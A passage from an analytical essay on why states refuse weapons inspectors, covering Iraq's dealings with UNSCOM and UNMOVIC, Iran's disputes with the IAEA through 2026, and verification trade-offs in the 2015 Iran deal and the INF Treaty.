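The best-known explanation after 2003, which scholars call deterrence by doubt, was that Saddam had given up his weapons but wanted Iran, Israel and rebels at home to suspect that he still had some. He gave this view some support in June 2004, when he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react if he kept the inspectors out. He added that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where an attack would do most damage. Saddam was a prisoner at the time and may have been using the threat from Iran as a respectable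 excuse. But if he meant the second remark, he was afraid of collateral information, because he expected what the inspectors learned to reach Iran.

Iraq's behavior also counts against the theory that it was bluffing about having weapons. It told the UN for years that it had none left, and it handed over a large archive in 1995. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for the theory in the captured records. In a recording that the chapter dates to 1998, Saddam worries that even his colleagues might believe Iraq has hidden weapons, and tells them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

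Another explanation starts from Iraq's earlier lies. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how the leadership had to decide how much to confess when neither confession nor denial was likely to end the sanctions. A new admission would prove that Iraq had lied before, and continued denial would leave the inspectors unsatisfied. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials, who feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it.

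According to the captured records, Kamel, who had directed much of the weapons work, warned at a meeting in May 1995 that if Iraq confessed only to its biological programme, the missiles would come up the next day and the nuclear programme the day after. He advised against admitting that Iraq had armed its biological weapons, and suggested asking specialists how to account for 17 tons of biological material without that admission. In July Iraq admitted to a biological programme but denied having put the agents into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan a month later and told the inspectors that it had.

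Iraq hid work it had already stopped. At Rashdiya, where its scientists had developed centrifuges to enrich uranium, workers stripped the building to its frame, carted away the topsoil and built an exact replica that would show no traces of uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of the cover-up, at first thought Saddam meant to restart the programme, but by 1993 he had concluded that the deceptions had more to do with foreign pressure. A refusal of this kind hides an old violation from people who might punish the state for it, which makes it different from both a protective refusal and a cover for present weapons work.

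*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Iraq's doubts that the sanctions would ever end. As early as August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. But in November 1993 Iraq accepted the long-term monitoring it had refused for two years, because it expected the Council to lift the sanctions soon afterwards. The Council did not, and over the next few years Saddam told his advisers several times that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

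American statements gave him good reason to think so. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it official policy to remove Saddam's government. Ekéus later said that lifting the sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders, and that this had been UNSCOM's biggest problem in persuading the Iraqis to cooperate.

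Despair over sanctions best explains why Iraq ended inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. It does not explain why Iraq had earlier let inspectors into weapons plants but stopped them at the gates of a barracks, since Iraq had no more to gain from opening the plants than the barracks. Koblentz's account explains the choice of sites, and Braut-Hegghammer's explains why Iraq held back documents and admissions. Iraq could have had all three motives at once. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam's main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to end the sanctions while keeping his regime secure.

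The Survey Group also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he tried to preserve his scientists' expertise for this purpose. It found no written plan, and the finding rests largely on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, although its analysts checked what they said against documents. If the finding is right, Iraq was not simply an innocent state with a security problem, even when it had no weapons, and the Security Council had a reason to want inspectors to stay even if they found nothing.

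### Obstruction before the eavesdropping

In late 1995 or early 1996, American intelligence began using the inspections as cover for eavesdropping. By then Iraq had been obstructing the inspectors for more than four years.

| Period | Iraq's obstruction | Reported eavesdropping through UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Hides weapons programmes, blocks several visits, and tries to stop inspectors from leaving with nuclear documents | None |
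| 1991–1993 | Refuses long-term monitoring | None |
| 1994–1995 | Threatens to end cooperation; denies having armed biological weapons | Engineer who designed the camera relays begins his visits in September 1995 |
| 1996–1997 | Obstructs visits to palaces and guards' premises; expels American inspectors | Portable scanners and camera relays in use from early 1996 |
| 1998 | Ends inspections in August and monitoring in October | NSA receivers in use from March |

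Iraq's early refusals had little to do with spying. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a car park because the team had found the documents it came for, which were about Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon.

Iraq could have feared spies before there were any hidden antennas. In 1991 American team leaders were reporting straight to Washington, and a list of former weapons plants would have been useful for choosing bombing targets. Tariq Aziz, Saddam's deputy prime minister, thought that admitting to forbidden weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. But a state that is hiding forbidden weapons is breaking the rules, so its refusal does not count as protective, however sincere its fear.

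By 1996 each side was reacting to the other. UNSCOM began investigating Saddam's guards because they had helped Iraq lie. According to the CIA's later studies, the Iraqis took this investigation as proof that the inspectors' real aim was to overthrow the government. The Iraqis were also listening to the inspectors' telephone calls and reading their faxes, and by early 1998 at the latest they knew that UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence. UNSCOM's own eavesdropping cannot have started the conflict, since it approved the scanners to find out how Iraq was hiding things, but it probably made the last two years worse.

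### How analysts read the refusals

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons work to hide. Coe and Vaynman report that some intelligence analysts suggested Iraq was protecting the regime's security, but had little effect. Years after the war, President George W. Bush still wondered why Saddam would have risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons. He was assuming that an innocent government loses nothing by letting inspectors in, but inspectors could learn about more than weapons.

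The CIA examined its own part in the mistake in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review of January 2006. The National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation at George Washington University, published a version with many passages blacked out after trying for almost six years to obtain it. *Misreading Intentions* traces the problem back to 1991, when Iraq's leaders expected brief and superficial inspections. According to passages reprinted by Time, the leadership "appears to have panicked" when the inspections proved more intrusive, and secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, along with the records. The Security Council had demanded that Iraq get rid of the weapons under international supervision. Destroying them without witnesses or paperwork made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove afterwards that it had complied.

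Most analysts kept their view of Iraq even after its conduct changed in 1995. After Kamel's defection, officials packed microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and papers into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on a farm he owned. A security officer then hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The Iraqis staged the discovery so that they could blame Kamel for everything, but the CIA later judged it a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, however, the boxes showed analysts how much Iraq had managed to hide, and they supposed that it must be hiding more. The review in Sass Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) concedes that Iraq's statements had become mostly true by late 1995, and that analysts had spent too little time considering that possibility.

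After that, it is hard to see what Iraq could have done to clear itself. Analysts suspected hidden weapons when it kept inspectors out, and took anything it disclosed as proof of earlier deceit. They were not surprised to find no direct evidence of a weapons programme, because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things. Coe and Vaynman conclude that American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons.

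Gaps in Iraq's accounts had the same effect. In a 2004 speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, CIA director George Tenet said that one "stream" of the agency's pre-war evidence was that the UN could not account for tons of chemical ingredients and hundreds of filled shells and bombs, and that Saddam refused to. Much of this uncertainty went back to the secret destruction of 1991. Iraq could not have produced the records it had destroyed, even if it had wanted to.

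Shortly before the war, American intelligence intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered subordinates to clean a site before UN inspectors arrived. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. According to *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (War on the Rocks), Iraqi records later showed that the government was worried that residue from a long-ended programme might give a false positive. *Iraq's Rejection Of UN Inspectors Led To Mistrust Over WMD* (Musings on Iraq, 2019) instead describes one of the intercepts as an order to search for leftover weapons so that Iraq could hand them over. On either account, the Americans heard the words correctly but misunderstood the reason for them. The same could have happened with some of the messages UNSCOM recorded in 1996, which the public knows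 only from officials' summaries.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and Iraq had then lied about it. The presidential commission that investigated the failure (the WMD Commission) found no sign that they had distorted the evidence. They believed what they told the president, but they were wrong. Others shared their views. A 2016 Brookings article cites as evidence a 2002 meeting in Washington attended by nearly twenty former UN inspectors. But some specialists gave the inspections more credit. In *Disarming Iraq*, a 2002 Arms Control Association briefing, Daryl Kimball said that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated most of Iraq's forbidden capabilities, even without its full cooperation.

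The CIA's reviewers blamed the analysts for concentrating on weapons and thinking "less on what would be most important for a paranoid dictatorship to protect" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*). The reviewers thought Saddam's government had wanted to preserve its reputation, security, technological capabilities and status. This only partly supports Koblentz, since security is one of four aims.

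### The new inspectorate

Offering Iraq inspectors with weaker ties to foreign intelligence would be one way to test whether fear of spies was behind its refusals. The Security Council came close to doing this in 1999. That March, a UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim advised it to rely on UN employees and recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors. Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC in December, offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated. China, France and Russia abstained.

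Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman in 2000. He welcomed intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. His rule prohibited arrangements like UNSCOM's for its scanner recordings, in which governments decoded the material and kept what interested them. But the rule could not prevent an inspector from talking to his former employers, or guarantee that donated equipment did only what it was supposed to do.

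Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years. It had stopped exporting oil in November 1999 to try to prevent the resolution, and it rejected the terms after the Council adopted them. By then it had less need of a bargain. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the sanctions were close to collapse in practice by the end of 1999, and Saddam's government associated inspectors with keeping the sanctions in place. The reforms may have removed one objection to inspections, but they did not give Iraq a reason to want them. Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, a hawkish prewar article, observed that Saddam became interested in inspections only when he thought an invasion was likely.

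The inspectors returned in November 2002, under a new resolution that gave the presidential sites no special protection. Within a week they entered a palace in Baghdad. By the time they left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. In January Blix told the Security Council that Iraq "has on the whole cooperated rather well", as MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) quotes him. He was speaking mainly of access, and was much more critical of Iraq's failure to answer old questions about its weapons. The inspectors found that two types of Iraqi missile could fly about 30 kilometres farther than the rules allowed, and they were supervising the destruction of one of the two types when the war began.

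Iraq held out longer against flights by American U-2 spy planes and private interviews with its scientists. It said it could not guarantee the planes' safety while American and British aircraft patrolled its skies, and accepted the flights only in February 2003. These objections fit a fear of espionage, because the US Air Force supplied the planes and a scientist alone with an inspector could reveal anything. They would also fit a fear of exposure, and Iraq had reason to worry about what its scientists might say even if it had no weapons. Braut-Hegghammer argues that in these months any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

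Iraq opened more sites to UNMOVIC than it had to UNSCOM in its last years, but the threat of invasion is a better explanation than the reforms. Threats had also made Iraq yield to UNSCOM. Iraq opened the eight presidential sites in 1998 when air strikes seemed imminent, and that November it briefly promised to resume cooperation for the same reason. The reforms had gained nothing between 2000 and the summer of 2002, when Iraq faced no serious threat. They may have helped Iraq to give way without humiliation, or made its cooperation last longer. But the threat was also much graver in 2002 than in 1998, and nobody can tell how Saddam would have treated UNSCOM if an invasion force had been gathering in Kuwait.

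There is little sign that the reforms convinced the Iraqis. In January 2003 Saddam publicly accused the new inspectors of intelligence work. The next month, according to Obeidi, the head of Iraq's military industries told a security meeting that Bush and the inspectors were creating a pretext for war and wanted to use Iraqi scientists "as tools for their hostile intentions". The suspicion continued after the war. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that captured scientists were surprised when a former American inspector asked them about old gaps in the weapons accounts, because they had assumed that these questions were only a ruse.

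The new inspectorate had little success in Washington either. Tierney's *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008) lists attacks on Blix in the American press, including one writer's claim that he was a liar whose political colours were "anti-US". His inspectors could report finding no stockpiles but could not establish what had happened to the missing weapons, and American officials were used to treating such gaps as evidence against Iraq. A better report would probably not have changed the outcome. In April 2002, seven months before the inspectors returned, Bush had told an interviewer that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go.

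## Iran and the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of collecting intelligence for its enemies, much as Iraq accused UNSCOM. American officials eventually confirmed part of Iraq's charge, but nobody has confirmed Iran's, and Iran has published little that outsiders could check. Still, Iran has stronger grounds than most states to worry about what inspectors learn, because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. Since the 2025 attacks, Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. The agency can no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium, enough for ten nuclear bombs if Iran enriched it further.

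Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Iran's 440 kg of uranium is enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from bomb grade. Iran denies wanting a bomb, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

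### Leaked reports and public interviews

Iran's best-supported complaint is that the agency's confidential reports leak. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the IAEA since 2019, sends them to member states, and news agencies often publish the main points the same day. Around the end of 2020, Reuters cited one such report as saying that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Iran threatened legal action and said the agency was responsible for protecting the information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

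The agency's reports have certainly leaked, although any of the many governments that receive them could be responsible. But the United States and Israel, the states Iran fears most, do not need leaks to learn what the agency has found. Both can read the reports legitimately, because the United States sits on the Board of Governors and Israel is a member of the agency.

On 27 February 2026 the Associated Press (AP) described a leaked report in which the agency said that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. The timing is weak evidence that they used the report to choose targets. Both countries had already struck Isfahan in 2025, and the agency had used commercial images, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether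 Iran has suspended* (2026) explains. AP later listed the targets of the February strikes as command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields, although attacks later in the war also hit nuclear plants.

In March, Iran's mission in Vienna protested that Grossi had discussed the location of the country's nuclear material in interviews. It called this an unauthorised disclosure of sensitive safeguards information and a breach of both the safeguards agreement and the agency's Statute, according to ILNA's *اعتراض ایران به افشای غیرمجاز اطلاعات از سوی گروسی*. Grossi has said several times that the uranium is probably still buried at the bombed plants. Iranian officials have said so too, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس انرژی اتمی خواستار اطلاع از سرنوشت ذخایر اورانیوم غنیشده ایران شد*, so the general location was not a secret. Whether he broke the rules depends on whether he was repeating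 what Iran had declared in confidence or drawing on satellite images and public statements.

### Scientists and the American reward

Iranian politicians also make a more serious accusation, that the agency helps Iran's enemies choose whom and what to attack. When parliament voted in June 2025 to suspend cooperation, it accused the agency of giving Israel and the United States intelligence that helped them strike nuclear facilities and "key personnel", according to Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025).

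Attacks on Iranian scientists had been going on for years by then. Inspectors meet the people who run nuclear plants, so they could plausibly collect names as collateral information. But an intelligence service can also find scientists through informants, intercepted calls or published papers, and parliament made its accusation without public evidence that any victim's name had leaked from the agency.

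The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants are also weak evidence that inspectors supplied the targets. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that every nuclear facility hit in the attacks had been on the IAEA's register and under inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If so, openness did not protect them. But the attackers could have known about the main plants without help from inspectors, because the plants had been widely known for years. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, before inspectors first went there.

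The complaint about scientists gained a firmer basis in November 2026, when the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, especially scientists, and about their movements. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, publicised the offer on 6 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*.

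Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the UN and Grossi that the $20 million US reward offer exposed scientists and technicians to assassination and sabotage. He asked Grossi to condemn it, keep inspection data from being used for intelligence and bring the matter before the Board (UA.News' *Iran urges UN, IAEA to condemn US $20m reward offer*). Iran also said the money could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi replied in a letter on 12 November that his staff would try to protect confidential information (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*).

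The offer is public, so anyone can confirm it without relying on Iran. It does not show that any inspector has sold information, but it makes Iran's fear of espionage more reasonable, even to someone who trusts Grossi completely, because an inspector who wanted the reward would act without the agency's knowledge. The agency's promise to guard its files does little to stop such an inspector from passing on what he remembers. Iran can refuse individual inspectors and has done so before, but it cannot tell in advance which of them would take the money.

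### When the tip comes from an enemy

IAEA inspectors cannot search a whole country, so information from governments helps them decide where to look. Supplying that information also lets a hostile government influence where they go. Israeli agents took part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israel shared documents from it with the agency.

In 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two sites that Iran had never declared. The Iranian mission in Vienna argued that the request had no legal basis because it relied on information from secret services. Grossi answered in June that the law was unambiguous. He said the agency accepts nothing at face value and checks such information against other sources before it asks for an explanation or a visit. By then Iran had been refusing for more than four months. According to Stiri pe Surse, an IAEA report said that Iran had apparently removed traces of past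 activities at both sites.

Iran let the inspectors in later that year. They found particles of man-made uranium at both places, Varamin and Marivan, as they had at a third undeclared place, Turquzabad, in 2019 (IAEA, 2025). In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's *GOV/2025/25, NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that Iran never gave technically credible explanations. In its formal reply, Iran rejected the assessment and insisted that it was honouring its safeguards agreement.

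The particles show that the agency had good reason to ask, and they make Iran's legal objection look like a way to gain time, but they do not fully answer the complaint. Checking a tip against other sources protects Iran from invented evidence, but an intelligence service can also pass on a true tip in the hope that inspectors will find out more than it knows. The service could then learn what they found through the Board, which receives the inspectors' reports and where the service's government may have a seat.

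### Stolen papers and chips in shoes

In June 2025 Iran said it had obtained a huge collection of secret Israeli documents, and an Iranian outlet published some of them as proof that Grossi worked with Israel. One was an Israeli request to meet him when he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Another contained emails between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA and someone at the University of Washington about a panel discussion. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* reports that the outlet called this person an IAEA representative without substantiating it. The JNS article first appeared in an Israeli newspaper, which is not a neutral source, but neither document, as the article describes them, shows Grossi giving Israel anything. Grossi said the stolen material probably concerned Israel's Soreq research centre, which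 the agency inspects.

Three months later Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said the papers included photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, which he took to show that Israel had been spying on Grossi. Israel would have had less reason to spy on him if he was already helping it, as Iran had earlier alleged, though both accusations could be true. If only Khatib's is true, Israel might have learned the agency's secrets without Grossi's knowledge, which would be closer to what Gellman reported about the camera relays in Iraq. According to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*, Khatib also said that Iran had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli military sites and attacked some of those sites during the June war. By his own account, Iran used stolen information to choose targets, as it fears others will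 do with what inspectors learn.

In July 2025, Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that guards found microchips in inspectors' shoes "every time" they searched them at nuclear sites. *Kayhan*, a newspaper close to the Supreme Leader, repeated the claim later that month. In Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025), Nabavian offers no device, date or inspector's name. Iran International is hostile to the Iranian government and might have left out supporting detail. But the story is also odd, because a state that kept catching inspectors with spying equipment could have refused those inspectors and shown the devices to the Board. A chip in a shoe may also be just a shop's stock tag. The claim remains unproven, though the hidden antennas in Iraq are a reason not to dismiss it outright.

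The IAEA, for its part, said in its report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Iran called this "slanderous" and complained that the agency had offered no proof. Grossi said the matter went back a few years. When a reporter asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and passed on, he said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments (NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that is often critical of Iran, says the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits.

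The agency's charge is more specific than Nabavian's, and the agency made it formally to its members, but outsiders have not seen the evidence for either charge. If the agency's charge is true, Iran could prepare its answers in advance, as Iraq could when it read UNSCOM's faxes. It would also partly support Iran's own complaint, because if Iran could obtain the agency's secrets, a better-equipped intelligence service could too.

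### Why the 2015 deal stopped short of military bases

Iran and six powers had worked around some of these fears in the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily, and they tracked Iran's uranium from the mine onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted far more inspection of its civilian plants than its safeguards agreement required.

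The deal let inspectors visit military bases, but not routinely. If the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work at one, it had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. Iran could propose another way to settle the question. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of a request for access, a commission of the parties to the deal had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough to approve its advice, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. The deal also barred requests aimed at interfering with Iran's military or other national security activities.

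This uneven access follows from the transparency-security trade-off. Iran had few military secrets in its enrichment plants, and inspectors who could account for all the uranium would probably notice a weapons programme before Iran had the material for a bomb. Inspectors therefore had less need to search military bases, where they would have seen the missiles and air defences Iran relied on against the countries threatening to bomb it.

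The drawback was that inspectors could be less sure Iran was not working on weapons design. Iran could clear out a small laboratory in 24 days, though uranium dust would be harder to remove. Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin in 2020, many years after the programme had ended.

The arrangement worked only while the agency could account for the uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran expanded its enrichment and reduced its cooperation. The bombing then blurred the distinction between enrichment plants and military bases, because a plant that had held few military secrets now contained evidence of what American bombs can do to a buried target and of what Iran had left.

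### Access since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed the enrichment plants on 22 June. Until then the agency had inspected sites in Iran almost daily.

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation less than a day into the ceasefire. The law, which President Masoud Pezeshkian signed in July, barred inspectors unless the Supreme National Security Council approved. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, says Iran's conditions for resuming cooperation were physical security for its nuclear sites, respect for what it considers its right to enrich uranium, and an end to resolutions it regards as political. Only the first has much to do with fear of attack. The analyst describes the law as both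 a defence against aggression and a calculated attempt to change the terms of Iran's dealings with the agency.

In Cairo that September, Grossi and Araghchi agreed on practical steps for resuming inspections, which Araghchi said took account of Iran's security concerns as well as the agency's technical needs (Press TV (2025)). The agreement collapsed within weeks, when UN sanctions on Iran came back into force.

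Iran still let inspectors into some facilities. By late February 2026 they had visited each undamaged facility at least once since the June war, except a power station under construction at Karun. But in a letter on 2 February Iran had told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression. The new war began on 28 February and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency acknowledged in June that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

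That month inspections became part of the peace negotiations. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum that called for a permanent end to the fighting and allowed 60 days to negotiate over the uranium and other disputes. Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. Grossi said on 24 June that the memorandum explicitly placed work on nuclear material under IAEA supervision, and that "to do that, we will have to inspect" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA chief says nuclear inspections in Iran will proceed despite objections*).

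Iran denied it. Its foreign ministry had already rejected reports of an invitation (Press TV's *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026)), and on 24 June Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said there was no plan to open the bombed sites. He said access would come only with a final agreement and after steps such as a practical end to all sanctions (RTVI's *Глава МАГАТЭ рассказал о доступе инспекторов в Иран*). The two sides may have read the same sentence differently. Grossi's description of it covers who will supervise future nuclear work but gives no date for a first visit. In July, Iranian leaders confirmed the ban on visits to any bombed facility.

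On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Reuters and AFP both confirmed the vote of 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the underlying breach was still Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, but the resolution also recalled a June demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Russia and China can veto any sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

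A few days later, from 12 to 15 September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. AP has called Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025. That claim contradicts the agency's February account and is probably true only of the period since the second war began. Eslami's claim that inspections of undamaged plants continue normally is hard to reconcile with a single visit in more than six months.

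### The reasons Iran gave in November 2026

In its formal communication to the agency, Iran blamed its refusal that November on public threats by the US president to attack its nuclear facilities again, and said the situation would not change until the "root causes" were dealt with. It also promised to resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

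In an interview on 15 November, Gharibabadi gave an explicitly espionage-related reason, saying the request to inspect the damaged plants was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", as Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports. There is little basis for his suspicion of the agency's motive, because the agency has to account for the uranium however much damage the bombs did. But inspectors probably would learn how effective the weapons were. Satellite images show craters and blocked tunnels, but not whether the centrifuges deep under Fordow still work. President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Inspectors could test that claim, and finding it false might provoke another attack.

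Two weeks later Eslami said that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war, once the agency condemned the attacks. He described the suspension as a wartime security measure that had nothing to do with secrecy, though the newsletter Savage Minds paraphrased him and his exact words may have been different. His denial of secrecy seems to contradict his claim earlier in the year that the pressure for inspections was an attempt to see what the bombing had done. He may have meant only that Iran was not hiding a violation. But keeping an enemy from learning the results of its attack is also secrecy, and it is the kind that would justify a protective refusal.

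Iran's conditions for lifting the ban do not all match these reasons. An end to the war would make whatever inspectors learned less dangerous, and the special rules for inspecting bombed sites that Eslami had demanded earlier might too. A condemnation by the agency or the lifting of sanctions would not, because the United States would learn just as much from an inspection afterwards. Iran seems to be both protecting information and using inspections to bargain, and the public statements do not show which matters more.

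Grossi told the Board on 18 November that technical steps could gradually lead back to normal safeguards and help build confidence for a wider agreement (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). At the end of the month, Iran was still refusing access to the bombed plants.

### Uranium that both inspectors and attackers want to find

The IAEA normally checks uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's 440.9 kg for more than a year, nor could it locate a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency therefore cannot give the assurance that safeguards exist to provide, although Grossi's statement is not a finding that Iran has diverted any uranium.

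To give it, inspectors must find the containers, check the seals and measure what is inside. Someone planning an air strike or a commando raid would want the same information. The American reward covers information about movements of nuclear material, which suggests that the United States does not know everything about the stock.

Iran's problem is harder than the ones Britain and Iraq faced, because Iran cannot prove that it still has all its uranium in peaceful storage without revealing where the uranium is. Covering up equipment or keeping inspectors out of certain rooms would not solve this. British stocks of war material and the arrangements for guarding Saddam were, at least in principle, separate from what inspectors needed to establish, so a careful inspectorate might have avoided some of them.

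How much an inspection would reveal to an attacker depends on whether Iran has moved its uranium. Grossi says it is where it was in June 2025, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg are at one site. If so, an attacker would learn little about the location from an inspection, but might learn whether the containers had survived and how easily Iran could reach them. If Iran has moved the stock, perhaps to protect it from another attack, an inspection could reveal a hiding place that its enemies don't know about. Refusing inspectors is therefore most useful to Iran if it has moved the uranium, which is also what would most alarm other states. Those states can't tell from a refusal whether Iran has moved the uranium or, if it has, whether it did so to protect it or to build a bomb.

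The same difficulty arises with the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector has ever seen. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the Israeli strikes began. The agency says it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran may be protecting an intact plant from an attack like the one on Natanz, or it may be enriching uranium there. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), but that observation does not cover a plant the agency cannot find.

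The agency could try to limit what it passes on, for example by reporting that the stock is complete without saying where it is. Past leaks give Iran little reason to rely on this, and a government with good satellites might track the inspectors' cars. Sending the uranium to a third country would work better, since nobody would then need to look for it in Iran, but Iran would lose its most valuable bargaining chip. The analyst writing for the Stimson Center says that Iranians regard such a transfer as a possible solution.

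The delay in inspections is making it harder for Iran to clear itself later. When inspectors return, they may find less than 440.9 kg, and Iran may say that the bombs destroyed the rest or buried it beyond reach. This could well be true, but the agency would struggle to confirm it after so long. Iraq had the same difficulty clearing itself after it secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991.

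## Inspections redesigned to reveal less

In other disputes, it has been easier than in Iran's to check a state's compliance without exposing its secrets. Negotiators have done this by limiting where inspectors go, what they see or what their instruments record, though each limit also makes cheating a little easier.

### A factory gate in the Urals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the banned missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused this demand, which would have opened almost any missile-related site on either side to inspectors.

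Washington risked little by making the demand while Moscow was sure to reject it. Once Mikhail Gorbachev began to support strict verification, American officials had to think about what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States about stealth technology, radar and military manufacturing. Coe and Vaynman report that people in the government came to call the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the Kellogg's cereal. The CIA advised doing without on-site inspections. Michael Krepon, a verification specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that searches could never guarantee finding every hidden weapon, and that the Soviets would be "opening our secret doors, too".

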